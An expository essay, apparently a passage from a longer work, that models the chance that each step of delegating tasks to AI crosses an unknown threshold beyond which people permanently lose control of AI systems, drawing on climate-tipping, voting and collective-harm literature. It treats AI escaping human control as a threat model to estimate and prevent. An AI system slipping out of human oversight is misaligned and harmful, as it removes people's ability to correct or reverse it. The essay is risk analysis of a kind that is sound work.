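A hazard of 1 in 2,000 is hard to justify because there is no long record of societies that delegated too much. But a person can estimate how likely the threshold is to lie at each point along the way, then use those estimates to calculate the chance that the next step crosses it. The calculation is short, but two people who agree on the overall risk can get answers for the same step that differ by a factor of thousands.

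### From a belief about the threshold to a figure for one step

Number the delegation steps from 1 onwards, and let *F*(*k*) be the probability she gives, before the first step, to the threshold lying at step *k* or earlier. The chance that step *k* is the one that crosses it is then *F*(*k*) − *F*(*k* − 1). By the time anyone takes step *k*, though, the earlier steps have all gone by without crossing it. To allow for that, she divides by the probability of getting that far:

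hazard of step *k* = [*F*(*k*) − *F*(*k* − 1)] / [1 − *F*(*k* − 1)]

Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance (call it *P*) that the threshold lies somewhere in the next 1,000 steps. Estimated before the first step, the chances of the individual steps must add up to *P*, so they average 1 in 10,000, though the chance for any particular step could be higher or lower.

If she has no idea where the threshold might be, she may spread the 10 percent evenly across the steps. Before the first step, each one then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold. After 500 safe steps, half of the 10 percent has been ruled out, and the hazard of step 501 is 0.0001 / (1 − 0.05), or about 1.05 in 10,000.

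But perhaps she has a reason to expect trouble around step 600, because that is roughly when the offices she knows would lose their last experienced staff. She then spreads the same 10 percent in a bell curve centred on step 600, with a standard deviation of 100 steps, so that about two thirds of it falls between steps 500 and 700. The hazards, in chances per 10,000, are:

| Step | Even spread | Bell curve around step 600 |
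|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.000015 |
| 501 | 1.05 | 2.5 |
| 600 | 1.06 | 4.2 |
| 800 | 1.09 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 0.0015 |

With the bell curve, step 600 is well over 200,000 times as risky as step 100. Assigning every step the average risk of 1 in 10,000 would enormously overstate the risk of step 100 and understate that of step 600 by a factor of four.

The figure for step 100 is tiny because that step lies five standard deviations from the centre of the bell curve, so it is only as reliable as her confidence in the curve. Suppose she admits a 1 percent chance that her reasons for expecting trouble around step 600 are worthless, in which case she would go back to the even spread. That chance alone gives step 100 a hazard of about 1 in a million, several hundred times the figure in the table. For a step far from where she expects the threshold, nearly all the risk comes from the possibility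 that she is wrong about where it is.

### What safe steps teach

In the even case, 500 safe steps cut the chance that a threshold still lies ahead from 10 percent to 0.05 / 0.95, or 5.3 percent. But that 5.3 percent is spread over 500 steps instead of 1,000, so each remaining step is slightly riskier than the first one was. A long record of safe delegation is therefore a reason to worry less about the whole sequence, but not a reason to think the next step is safer than the ones before it.

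Lemoine and Traeger (2012) calculate the equivalent chance for climate change in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*. They model a world in which warming past some unknown temperature permanently changes how the climate behaves, and they treat every temperature between the highest one reached so far and an upper bound as equally likely to be the threshold. The chance that a small rise in temperature crosses it is then the size of the rise divided by the distance left to the bound. In their main version, the bound is 4.27°C and the expected threshold, as of 2005, is 2.5°C, which puts the starting point at 0.73°C. From there, warming by another tenth of a degree has a 2.8 percent chance of crossing the threshold. From 3°C, if the threshold has not yet been crossed, the same rise has a 7.9 percent chance.

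The hazard nearly triples there, while in the delegation example it hardly moves. The difference lies in how sure each person was at the outset that there was a threshold to find. Lemoine and Traeger's policymaker is certain that it lies below 4.27°C, so each safe tenth of a degree squeezes the same certainty into a smaller space. Someone equally certain of a threshold within 1,000 delegation steps would start with a hazard of 1 in 1,000, reach 1 in 500 at step 501, and know for sure that step 1,000 would be the disaster if she ever got there. If she started out 90 percent confident that there was none, most of what she learns from safe steps is that she was probably right. (Lemoine and Traeger make room for this too. They point out that the probability on temperatures the world will never reach can count as the chance that there is no tipping point.)

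Safe steps are also weaker evidence against a threshold if she expected the danger to come late. With the bell curve, 500 safe steps lower the chance of a threshold ahead only from 10 to 8.5 percent, because the curve puts little probability on a threshold that early. Beyond step 600 the hazard falls, which it would not do if she had been certain that a threshold existed. By step 800, the most likely explanation for 800 safe steps is that no threshold exists.

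All of this assumes that the threshold stays where it is. Tsur and Zemel, in *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events*, separate two kinds of uncertainty about a natural resource, such as the water in a lake, whose decline could make an ecosystem collapse. In the first kind, the collapse happens at a fixed level of the resource, and the managers simply do not know what it is. If they stop drawing the stock down, the risk ends, because every level they have already visited is safe. There is then a whole range of levels at which the best policy is to stay put. Going further would risk the collapse, and going back would give up benefits without making anyone safer. (They had found a similar range for air pollution in *Accounting for global warming risks*.)

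In the second kind, a forest fire or disease outbreak sets off the collapse, and a smaller stock only makes the ecosystem less able to withstand such shocks. Surviving last year at a given stock level does not show that the level is safe, because next year's fire may be worse. A larger stock reduces the risk, but no policy eliminates it.

Delegation to AI probably involves some of each. A country may be able to cope without its AI systems in an ordinary year but not during a war or a large cyberattack. Suppose that at today's level of delegation there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a shock from which people never regain control. If the country delegates nothing more for a century, it still runs a 9.5 percent risk over that time. A further step that raises the yearly chance to 1.01 in 1,000 adds about 9 in 10,000 to the century's risk, as long as nobody reverses it. The step's expected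 harm is this addition multiplied by the size of the disaster, because the 9.5 percent comes from other steps and from the shocks themselves. Tsur and Zemel describe the extreme case, in which using more of the resource does not change the chance of collapse. The collapse then gives the managers no reason to use less, however terrible it would be.

### When the damage shows late

People can learn from a safe step only if they can tell it was safe. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models a policymaker who learns where the threshold is from how the climate responds in each period, so the result of each step is known promptly. Delegation to AI is unlikely to give such quick feedback. For example, a transport authority may lose the last person who could run its signals by hand and not find out until it needs that person years later.

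Go back to the even spread, and suppose that crossing the threshold has no visible effect until 200 steps later. After 500 steps, nobody has noticed anything wrong. If the threshold had been among the first 300 steps, the damage would have shown by now, so the silence rules those out. It tells nobody anything about steps 301 to 500. The chance that the threshold is already behind is therefore:

(200 × 0.0001) / (1 − 300 × 0.0001) = 0.02 / 0.97 ≈ 2.1 percent

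So there is about a 2 percent chance that the catastrophe is already on its way, whatever anyone does about step 501. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, call this probability the legacy of the past. They compare the situation to skating on thin ice, where the first crack comes some time before the ice gives way, except that in their model nobody detects the crack.

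They complain that earlier economists assumed this uncertainty away in one of two ways. In some models the catastrophe is inevitable, and policy can only delay or soften it. In others, the absence of a catastrophe proves that nobody has triggered one. Both are special cases of Liski and Salanié's model, with a legacy of one and zero respectively. Between these extremes, they let the delay be random, so that a triggered catastrophe has the same chance of arriving at each moment, however long it has been pending. If the delay in the delegation example were random in this way and averaged 200 steps, the legacy after 500 steps would be 1.9 percent, almost the same as before.

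Whether the delay is fixed or random matters more once people pause. If the delay is always exactly 200 steps, pausing for the time 200 steps would have taken shows whether an earlier step crossed the threshold, because any damage must have appeared by then. If the delay is random, the same pause only lowers the legacy from 1.9 to 0.7 percent. A longer pause lowers it further but never to zero.

Because of the delay, a clean record built up quickly should reassure people much less than one built up slowly, even if the amount of delegation is the same. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) studies a threshold that can be crossed without anyone noticing, after which a catastrophe may strike at any time. It compares two histories that end at the same level. If the growth came early and the level then stayed almost constant, survival is good evidence that the threshold is still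 ahead. If the level rose sharply only a short time ago, survival is almost no evidence of that. Suppose, for example, that the damage takes five years to appear. One country delegated 500 tasks twenty years ago and then stopped, while another delegated the same 500 in the last four years, and neither has had any trouble. Under the even spread, the first can be sure that it has not crossed the threshold, while the second still has the full 5 percent chance of having done so.

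The legacy also lowers the chance that the next step causes the catastrophe. Step 501 can't cross the threshold if an earlier step already has, so its chance of doing so is 1.03 in 10,000, slightly below the 1.05 in 10,000 it would be if people knew the threshold hadn't been crossed. A large legacy would reduce the chance by a lot, and someone could then argue that her step probably comes too late to matter.

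Liski and Salanié show when that excuse works. In their condition for when to stop, the expected harm of going a little further has two parts. The first is the chance that the catastrophe has not yet been triggered, times the hazard, times the damage it would do. The second is the chance that it has already been triggered, times the extra damage that going further would then cause. As the legacy grows, the first part counts for less and the second for more. If the damage would be much the same however far people had gone, the second part is small, and a larger legacy makes the best policy bolder, which the economists call fatalism. If the damage depends heavily on how far people have gone when the catastrophe arrives, a larger legacy makes the best policy more cautious. People should then pull back first, and go forward again only as years pass without a catastrophe.

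Delegation looks more like the second case. Losing control of AI systems that handle payrolls and timetables would be bad, but it would be much worse if those systems also ran the water supply. So a step taken after the threshold could still do serious harm by adding to what people lose, and "it may already be too late" is a poor reason for taking it.

### Budolfson's T-shirt seller

These calculations assume that people don't know where the threshold is. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that in real life people usually know enough to put their chance of crossing one at practically zero. He is criticizing an argument by Kagan, Peter Singer and Alastair Norcross about buying factory-farmed chicken. In a simple version, every ten-thousandth purchase causes farmers to raise another 10,000 birds. A buyer who has no idea where she is in the count has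 a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing all 10,000 to be raised, so her expected effect is one bird. More generally, the three philosophers claim that the expected effect of one act equals the average effect of all acts of its kind.

Budolfson replies with the example of Richard, who prints T-shirts in his basement. Every month Richard prints 20,000 shirts, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbour to burn. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. The threshold is therefore the 18,001st sale, which would cause him to print 5,000 more shirts. By the reasoning about chickens, each buyer should expect to cause about one extra shirt. But a buyer who knows how Richard's business works knows that her purchase will almost certainly cause none.

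Budolfson gives no exact probabilities, but it is easy to supply some. Suppose that the number of shirts other people buy follows a bell curve with an average of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500. Her purchase makes a difference only if they buy exactly 18,000, which is six standard deviations above the average. The chance of that is about 1.2 in 100 billion, so her expected effect is:

5,000 × 0.000000000012 ≈ 0.00000006 shirts

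That is 6 in 100 million shirts rather than one, because the jump is not nearly large enough to make up for how small the chance is.

The spare shirts are a buffer, meaning slack that absorbs small changes and keeps them away from a threshold. Budolfson thinks real supply chains are full of buffers. A supermarket sells meat past its date to a dog food plant. A rancher who owns his land raises as many cattle as he can afford, and would hardly change the number if their price moved by a cent. When someone turns off her lights, the voltage in her neighbourhood changes too little for the power company to measure. He says these buffers don't need to be large, as long as people can rely on them. The chance of making a difference depends mostly on the distance to the nearest tipping point, and much less on the number of people involved. He compares it to voting in an election where one candidate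 has a dependable lead.

Suppose a benefits agency has forty caseworkers who can assess claims by hand and would need only ten in an emergency. Its director wants to let an AI system write one more type of letter. She can defend this step by saying that a threshold may exist somewhere, but that she knows this step is nowhere near it.

### Whether anyone knows the distance

Hedden does not think buffers defeat the argument, because they only move thresholds. If buffers make thresholds rarer, each crossing will normally have a larger effect, which roughly offsets the smaller chance of crossing one. Budolfson denies that the two offset each other, and uses his example of the ranchers to explain why. Hedden responds that the example covers only the short run. A rancher may raise as many cattle as he can afford this year, but lower profits leave him with less money next year, and may persuade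 someone else to keep sheep instead.

Hedden's diagnosis of the T-shirt case matters more for AI. The expected effect there is tiny because the buyer in Budolfson's example knows both where the threshold is and how many shirts other people tend to buy. Such information usually lowers the expected effect because, when thresholds are rare, nearly everyone who knew all the facts would learn that her act makes no difference. The few people at a threshold would learn that theirs makes an enormous one. A person who knows only that buffers exist cannot tell which group she is in. Hedden doubts that even experts in the meat industry could say roughly where its thresholds lie, especially over the long run.

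In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, Chappell objects that Budolfson's argument also depends on total consumption being stable or at least predictable. He says that someone who is thinking of giving up meat for moral reasons should be quite unsure how many others are about to do the same. In the T-shirt example, if the standard deviation of next month's sales doubled from 500 to 1,000, the expected effect of one purchase would rise from 0.00000006 shirts to about 0.02, which is more than 300,000 times as large. If sales were equally likely to be anything from 15,000 to just under 20,000, the expected effect would be exactly one shirt, as the original argument claims.

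For AI, the replies seem stronger than the objection. Richard's buyer knows the threshold exactly, but nobody knows how much delegation would make people permanently lose control of AI systems, and nobody has shown that such an amount exists. Delegation also grows as AI systems improve, at a rate that is hard to predict, while Richard's sales stay near a familiar average. Finally, Richard renews his buffer every month when he prints a new batch. The benefits agency's spare caseworkers retire, and if the agency trains nobody to replace them, the buffer that made the last step safe will not be there for the next one.

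But ignorance does not by itself justify an even spread. Budolfson says that treating all possibilities as equally likely might be reasonable for someone who knew only the average effect, but that real people nearly always know more. Even someone who knew nothing more could divide the possibilities in different ways. She could treat each of the 1,000 steps as equally likely to be the threshold. Or she could think the threshold equally likely to lie among the first ten steps, the next ninety or the last nine hundred, which also sounds like an honest expression of ignorance. Each of the first ten steps would then have, on average, 90 times the chance of each of the last nine hundred. Both beliefs give the same overall chance of 10 percent, and nobody knows anything about AI that would favor one over the other. The average of 1 in 10,000 is a reasonable starting assumption for a step about which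 nobody knows anything special, but it is not a measurement.

(Lemoine and Traeger also consider a policymaker who dislikes relying on probabilities she has so little confidence in. When the hazard is small, they find, this dislike makes her willing to give up more to reduce it. In their climate simulations the effect on the best carbon tax is slight.)

There are also cases in which Budolfson is right, and Hedden mentions one in a footnote. Richard might deliberately arrange his business so that sales never come near the threshold, which would keep them far apart even if the buyer knew neither number. Hedden sees no such arrangement in the meat industry, where many producers act independently and none controls the total. Some institutions do make this kind of arrangement for AI. An airline could require its pilots to fly by hand for a certain number of hours, and suspend further automation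 whenever they fell short. If the airline really enforces the rule, a manager there can rely on it without knowing exactly how much skill a pilot can safely lose.

Nobody enforces such a rule for the world as a whole, and the situation is closer to that of the meat industry. So the director of the benefits agency may be right that her agency could still take its work back, but not know how her step affects the wider system. If her software supplier is also replacing staff at forty other agencies, they may all be counting on the same spare caseworkers she would need in an emergency. Local knowledge can show that a step is far from a local threshold, or that it is close to one, as when the last engineer who can restart a power grid without AI retires.

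### One hidden threshold or many separate risks

So far the danger has come from the amount of delegation. It could also come from each thing that AI systems do. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose a model in which every action by an AI system has its own small chance of contributing to a loss that nobody can undo. If action *j* has the chance *p*ⱼ, and the actions are independent of one another given the state of the world, the chance of at least one such loss among *N* actions is:

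1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

When every action has the same chance *p*, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Shu and Wei conclude that the total risk keeps growing with the number of actions even though each one is nearly harmless, and that organisations often mistake a low error rate for a low overall risk.

The two models can be hard to tell apart for a single step. A total risk of 10 percent over 1,000 independent steps requires a chance of about 1.05 in 10,000 for each. The evenly spread threshold gives the same chance for step 501 if the first 500 were safe. The risk over the next 500 steps is then 5.1 percent if steps are independent and 5.3 percent if there is a threshold, so nobody could tell which model was true by watching whether things went wrong.

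The two kinds of risk differ when AI systems keep doing the tasks they already have. If the risk comes from a hidden threshold, a society that has delegated 1,000 tasks without crossing it can leave those tasks with AI indefinitely at no further risk. If every action carries risk, a society that has escaped disaster so far faces another 10 percent chance of it over the next 1,000 actions, and a 65 percent chance over the next 10,000. Pausing new delegation would end the first kind of risk, apart from any damage already on its way, but not the second, because the systems would keep acting.

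A safe record also raises the estimated risk of the next step if the threshold is evenly spread, whereas with independent risks it can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged. If someone already knows the risk of each action, a thousand safe actions shouldn't change her estimate for the next one, just as a run of sixes doesn't change the odds for a die known to be fair. If she doesn't know the risk, a safe record can lower her estimate. For example, she might start out thinking that a risk of 1 in 1,000 per action and no risk at all are equally likely. After 1,000 safe actions, she should put the chance that there is any risk at only 27 percent, and her estimate for the next action falls from 5 in 10,000 to 2.7 in 10,000.

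A delegation step is also different from an action. Handing an AI system the job of approving refunds is one step, but it may lead to a million approvals a year. If each approval had a one in a billion chance of contributing to an irreversible loss, the step would carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000 for every year the system kept the job. Estimating the harm of such a step requires knowing how many actions will follow from it and how soon somebody could take the job back.

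Shu and Wei's argument is theoretical, gives no data on how large these chances are, and depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the average chance per action never falls below some fixed positive number. Without that floor, the chance per action could fall faster than the number of actions grows, and the total risk would fall. The second is that actions fail independently, which is doubtful when thousands of copies of one model share the same flaws. If all the copies would fail in exactly the same circumstances, a thousand acting at once would be little more likely than one to produce a failure, but any failure would involve all of them. Shu and Wei also count events such as the sale of a large financial holding as irreversible losses. Such a sale can be ruinous without people losing control of AI, so the chance of the catastrophe itself must be smaller than the chance of any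 irreversible loss in this broader sense.

Probably neither model fits every step. The slow loss of staff who could take work back fits a threshold, because the risk depends on how many of them are left. An AI system with the authority to shut down a power station or move very large sums of money fits the model of separate risks, because one bad decision could do the damage by itself. Shu and Wei's remedy for systems like that is to give AI no authority over decisions that are very hard to reverse, so that the number of actions it takes elsewhere matters much less.

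## Allowing for what other people will do

A delegation step is pivotal if the catastrophe would not have happened without it. A step can cross the threshold without being pivotal, because if the person who took it had held back, somebody else's step might have crossed it an hour later. A high hazard therefore doesn't show that holding back would have prevented anything. Kagan noticed this problem in his own argument and corrected it.

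In Kagan's example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Whether a buyer makes a difference depends on the day's final total, not on the buyer's place in the queue. Kagan points out that if exactly 25 people buy a chicken that day, every one of them makes a difference, because without any one of them the butcher would have sold 24 and ordered nothing. If 67 people buy a chicken, nobody makes a difference, not even the 50th buyer, whose purchase set off the second order. If he had walked past, the next customer would have become the 50th, and the butcher would still have ordered two crates.

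This does not change the expected harm. A buyer who has no idea how many others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance that the total will be a multiple of 25, so she should still expect to add one chicken to the order. But if she knows that exactly 66 other people will buy, her purchase adds none, and Kagan accepts that his argument then gives her no reason to refrain.

### One threshold and an uncertain total

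The butcher reaches a threshold every 25 sales, so total sales are never far from one. The catastrophe can happen only once, and delegation could continue well past the threshold that triggers it. Suppose that threshold is at step 400 and people eventually take 700 steps. Step 400 crosses the threshold, but none of the 700 steps is pivotal, because staying below it would have required leaving out 301 of them. If people stop at exactly 400, all 400 steps are pivotal, including the first, which someone may have taken years before anyone was worried.

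Write *T* for the threshold and *M* for the final number of steps, including the one a person is now considering. Her step is pivotal only if *M* equals *T*. If the two are independent, the chance of that is:

P(*M* = 1) × P(*T* = 1) + P(*M* = 2) × P(*T* = 2) + …

If *M* and *T* are each equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000, each of the 1,000 terms is one in a million, so her step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being pivotal. The catastrophe happens whenever *M* is at least as large as *T*, which has a probability of just over 50 percent. People take 500.5 steps on average, and dividing the probability of the catastrophe by that number also gives 1 in 1,000, so in this case the average accurately reflects the effect of one step.

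Now suppose there is a 99 percent chance that people will take more than 1,000 steps, and a 1 percent chance that they will stop somewhere between 1 and 1,000. The probability of the catastrophe rises to 99.5 percent, but the chance that her step is pivotal falls to 1 in 100,000. When the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the first 1,000 steps, the chance of being pivotal is the chance that delegation stops within those steps, divided by 1,000. Because people will almost certainly go past 1,000 steps, she can be almost sure both that the catastrophe will happen and that her step won't affect whether it does.

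Kagan thinks the total would be irrelevant if each act had a fixed chance of triggering the harm, whatever other people did, because only the person who triggered it would make a difference. That is right if every trigger does its own damage, but people can permanently lose control only once. If 10,000 AI actions each have a 1.05 in 10,000 chance of causing the loss, the total risk is 65 percent. An action makes a difference only if it would cause the loss and none of the other 9,999 would. The chance of that is 0.37 in 10,000, about a third of the action's own risk, and that chance shrinks toward zero as the number of actions grows.

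### How sure anyone can be that others will go on

Much depends on how confident a person can be that delegation will continue. Philosophers have had a similar argument about voting. Jason Brennan imagines an election with 122,293,322 voters, each with a 50.5 percent chance of supporting a candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the public. The expected value of one vote for that candidate is 4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰ dollars, far too small to justify the effort of going to vote.

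Barnett replies in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* that this figure comes from treating voters as independent tosses of a coin whose bias is known exactly. With so many tosses, a candidate at 50.5 percent is practically certain to win, but real favourites sometimes lose. Barnett instead supposes that a million other people will vote and that the underdog has a 10 percent chance. He assumes that when a favourite fails to get a majority, she comes within ten percentage points of her opponent at least half the time. That gives at least a 5 percent chance that she gets between 45 and 50 percent of the vote, which covers about 50,000 possible totals. He also assumes that a tie is at least as likely as any worse result for her, so the chance of a tie is at least 0.05 / 50,000, or one in a million.

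For delegation, the underdog's chance of winning corresponds to the chance that people stop in time. If that were 10 percent, and if people who stopped in time usually stopped just short of the threshold, a single step would have a reasonable chance of being pivotal. But nobody has data to support the second assumption, as Barnett does for his assumption about narrow defeats. In US Senate races between 2010 and 2018, favourites who lost came within ten points about 92 percent of the time.

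Barnett also admits that his reasoning fails when the likely results fall into two separate groups, as they might for someone who has two conflicting polls and suspects that one is fraudulent. Delegation may be such a case, because governments might agree on a strict limit early or never agree on one. A stop just short of the threshold would then be unlikely, even if an early stop were quite likely.

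Warnings could have the opposite effect. If people slow down when they find they can barely reverse what their AI systems have done, delegation will often stop near the threshold, and steps taken there will matter more than average.

### Bringing the crossing forward

A step that doesn't change whether people cross the threshold can still change when they cross it. If people around the world take 1,000 comparable steps a day, they take one every 86.4 seconds on average. If someone skips one, people cross the threshold one step later, a delay of about 86 seconds.

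Those 86 seconds have some value, because for eight billion people they add up to about 22,000 years of life with humans still in control. But if the loss of control would otherwise last 10,000 years, the delay avoids only a tiny fraction of it.

More importantly, people might stop delegating for good during those 86 seconds, in which case leaving out the step would prevent the catastrophe rather than delay it. If the chance of such a stop is 1 percent a year around that time, the chance that it falls in a given 86 seconds is about 1 in 37 million. That chance of avoiding a loss of 10,000 years of control is worth 2.4 hours of control on average, a hundred times as much as the delay. So even when delegation looks unstoppable, most of the expected harm of a step may come from the small chance that people will stop.

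Some philosophers think a person has a reason to hold back even when the harm will happen anyway. *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) discusses Barry and Øverland's proposal that the reason comes from the chance that the person's act will be among the conditions that actually bring the harm about. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* argues that people have a reason not to make a harm more secure. In the example with a threshold of 400 and a total of 700, people could have avoided the catastrophe by leaving out 301 steps. One more step would raise that number to 302, making the catastrophe more secure.

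These may be good reasons, but they don't add to the expected harm. Helping to cause a catastrophe that would have happened anyway does not make the catastrophe larger. Making it harder to avoid raises its probability only if people might leave out just enough steps to avoid it, and the chance of being pivotal already includes that possibility.

### How one step changes the number of other steps

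So far, we have assumed that leaving out one step reduces the total by exactly one. Kagan sets aside the influence that one purchase has on other buyers, though he says it is often significant and may be decisive. With delegation, influence on other people could easily be a step's largest effect.

Let *q* be the chance that someone else takes the step if she doesn't, and let *r* be the average number of further steps to which each step directly leads. If *r* is below 1, leaving out one step reduces the total by roughly:

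(1 − *q*) / (1 − *r*)

A consultancy might refuse to automate a bank's complaints department. If there is a 90 percent chance that a rival takes the job, and each step leads to an average of 0.5 further steps, the refusal removes only 0.2 steps and delays the crossing by 17 seconds. If no rival would take the job and each step leads to an average of 0.9 further steps, the refusal removes ten steps and delays the crossing by more than 14 minutes. If each step leads to one or more others, delegation keeps growing by itself until something else stops it.

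A step also has less effect if it is easy to reverse. If a clerk lets an AI system draft her letters for a month, then goes back to writing them herself before anyone crosses the threshold, she has not added to the total.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) explains why one person's delegation might lead to more. In the model, people choose how carefully to check AI output. The most careful accept a conclusion only after working through the reasons themselves, and the least careful accept everything unless an error is obvious. People adjust how carefully they check according to how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Someone who mainly wants to get a lot done may settle into accepting everything, because she checks too little to find the errors that would make her check more.

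Hila describes the choice between two such people as a prisoner's dilemma. Each can check responsibly or delegate as much as possible, with these payoffs:

| | The other checks | The other delegates |
|---|---|---|
| She checks | *R* | *S* |
| She delegates | *T* | *P* |

Each person does best by delegating alone (*T*), next best if neither delegates (*R*), worse if both do (*P*), and worst if only the other does (*S*). Each does better by delegating whatever the other does, so both delegate and get *P*, although both would have preferred *R*. Two translators might be in this position if the one who checks her work loses clients to the one who doesn't, and their customers get worse translations when neither checks.

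Hila then adds the pull of doing what everyone else does. In slightly simpler notation, if *n* people delegate, the value of delegating to each of them is:

*Q*(*n*) / *C* + *b* × *n*

Here *Q* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, and *b* is the benefit that each additional user brings by working in the same way. Hila argues that beyond some number of users, quality falls because errors spread and people become worse at spotting them. But delegating still becomes more attractive as long as *b* is larger than the fall in *Q*/*C*. If another thousand users lower *Q*/*C* by 2 and raise the benefit of working alike by 3, people will keep joining while their results get worse. Even people who would rather check their work join, because checking puts them at a disadvantage once most others have stopped. Hila calls this delegation lock-in.

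The number of people who follow one person's step depends on how many others each of them waits for before acting, an idea that Hila takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In a group of a hundred firms, one might hand its accounts to an AI system whatever the rest do, another might follow once one firm has done it, another once two have, and so on. The first firm's step then leads to 99 more. But if the firm that was waiting for one other decides to wait for two, nobody follows the first firm, even though its step looks the same from the outside.

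In the prisoner's dilemma part of Hila's account, delegating is best whatever the other person does, so one person's restraint gives nobody else a reason to hold back. In the part where people wait for a critical mass, one person's restraint can stop a whole chain of others from delegating. Hila expects real situations to mix the two but has no data on the proportions. The lock-in is also into poor work rather than a permanent loss of control, and Hila thinks it may break down once undetected errors become common. The model therefore gives a reason to think that *r* could be high, but no estimate of it.

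Competition can also hurt a firm that holds back. In a paper collected by Campbell and Torpman in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (2024), Budolfson imagines a stampede in which everyone would be better off if everyone stopped, but anyone who stops alone will be badly hurt and help nobody. He concludes that each person should keep running, and that asking "what if everyone did that?" does not settle what one person should do. This seems right for a firm whose rivals will delegate just as much whatever it does. But Budolfson stipulates that stopping alone helps nobody. A firm that keeps its human staff may ease the pressure on its rivals to cut theirs, and it maintains a pool of skilled people whom other firms may need to hire.

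Feedback can arise even when nobody competes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models *N* people and AI systems that influence one another's beliefs, with λ₁ and λ₂ as the degrees of trust between the people and the AI. The critical point is where (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1. When this quantity was 0.9, the group's beliefs moved toward the truth, and when it was 1.1, they settled on something false in all 15 simulations. If λ₁λ₂ is 0.01, growing from 91 members to 111 raises the quantity from 0.9 to 1.1, even if the newcomers are no more trusting than the rest. The model concerns beliefs and not control, but it shows how each new user can make AI more dangerous for those who already use it.

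Some steps make it harder for other people to turn back. Suppose a transport ministry closes the only college where people learn to run railway signals by hand, and this lowers the threshold from 420 steps to 400. The closure has the same effect as 20 ordinary steps, and it is pivotal if the total ends up anywhere from 400 to 419.

### One user, one firm and one government

In the earlier example, the threshold is 400 steps and the expected total is 700, so someone would have to remove 301 steps to prevent the catastrophe. A person who lets an AI system plan her holidays controls one of them. Nobody else will take that step in her place, but few people will copy her, and she can plan next year's holiday herself. Her step is pivotal only if the total is exactly 400. The argument still implies that her step carries some expected harm, but it is weakest in cases like hers.

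A software firm that has sold its system to 350 offices seems far more powerful, but its effect depends on what those offices do if it withdraws the system. If they all went back to human staff, the total would fall to 350, which is below the threshold. If rivals took over 80 percent of them, the total would fall by only 70 steps, to 630. An AI company that pauses while its competitors carry on faces the same difficulty. The argument is strong against a firm mainly when its rivals can't yet offer what it sells, or when they tend to follow its lead.

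A government that runs 350 tax and benefits offices is harder to replace. If it continues to have people do their work, no rival can automate the offices instead, so it can prevent the catastrophe by itself. It can also keep training colleges open and, as Hila suggests, use audits, disclosure rules and penalties to discourage careless delegation by everyone else. The argument is therefore strongest for governments, though weaker where they compete with one another. A government that automates its army because it expects its enemies to do the same is in much the same position as the software firm.

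Firms can gain some of a government's power by agreeing to hold back together. Suppose five firms control 70 steps each and no outsider can replace them. No single firm could prevent the catastrophe alone, but if all five hold back, the total falls from 700 steps to 350. If one firm then breaks the agreement, the total rises to 420, and that firm's decision is pivotal.

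## Weighing the chance of catastrophe against the benefit of the step

Even a step that might be pivotal can be worth taking. The AI system may catch cancers that doctors miss, or pay benefits in a day instead of a month. The triggering argument gives only a step's expected harm, so a person deciding whether to take the step also needs to know what good it would do.

### The break-even rule

Write *B* for the benefit of a step, *L* for the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *p* for the chance that the step is pivotal. The expected harm is then *p* × *L*, so she should take the step only if:

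*p* < *B* / *L*

If the step is also certain to do some graded harm, she subtracts that from *B* first.

Suppose a hospital group is thinking of letting an AI system decide which emergency patients doctors see first. (All the figures here are invented.) The group expects its patients to gain 1,000 years of healthy life in total, and it puts the chance that this step causes the catastrophe at 1 in a billion. It also has to say how bad a permanent loss of control over AI would be:

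| Cost of the catastrophe | *L*, in years of healthy life | Break-even chance | Expected harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year for each of 8 billion people | 8 billion | 1 in 8 million | 8 years | Take it |
| Twenty years for each of them | 160 billion | 1 in 160 million | 160 years | Take it |
| Twenty years for each of them and for 100 billion people born later | 2.16 trillion | 1 in 2.16 billion | 2,160 years | Refuse |

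The hospital is the same in every row. The verdict depends on how well people would live under AI systems they could not control, and on how much people not yet born should count. It also depends on *p*. If *p* is 1 in 3 billion, the expected harm in the last row falls to 720 years and the step passes. Since reasonable estimates of *p* can differ by a factor of thousands, we can be confident in the rule's answer only when the benefit is very large or very small.

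A step that passes the test is better than doing nothing, but another option may be better still. Suppose the hospital could have a doctor confirm each of the system's decisions. This would keep 900 of the 1,000 years and cut the chance of catastrophe to a tenth of its level under full delegation. In the second row, full delegation is worth 1,000 − 160 = 840 years, and delegation with a doctor's check is worth 900 − 16 = 884. The hospital should therefore keep the doctor's check, even though full delegation passes the test.

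### The risks of not delegating

Holding back has dangers of its own. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligent AI might cure. He compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, unless it kills everyone at once, which has a chance of *x*. Building it raises life expectancy if:

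(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. Including future generations would greatly lower the acceptable risk, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a delay would do them little harm. He also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so we cannot credit every small step of delegation with the enormous benefit of superintelligence. For example, a council that lets an AI system handle parking fines does not bring a cure for ageing closer. A firm also cannot count a benefit that a rival would have provided anyway, for the same reason that it should not count a catastrophe that would have happened without it.

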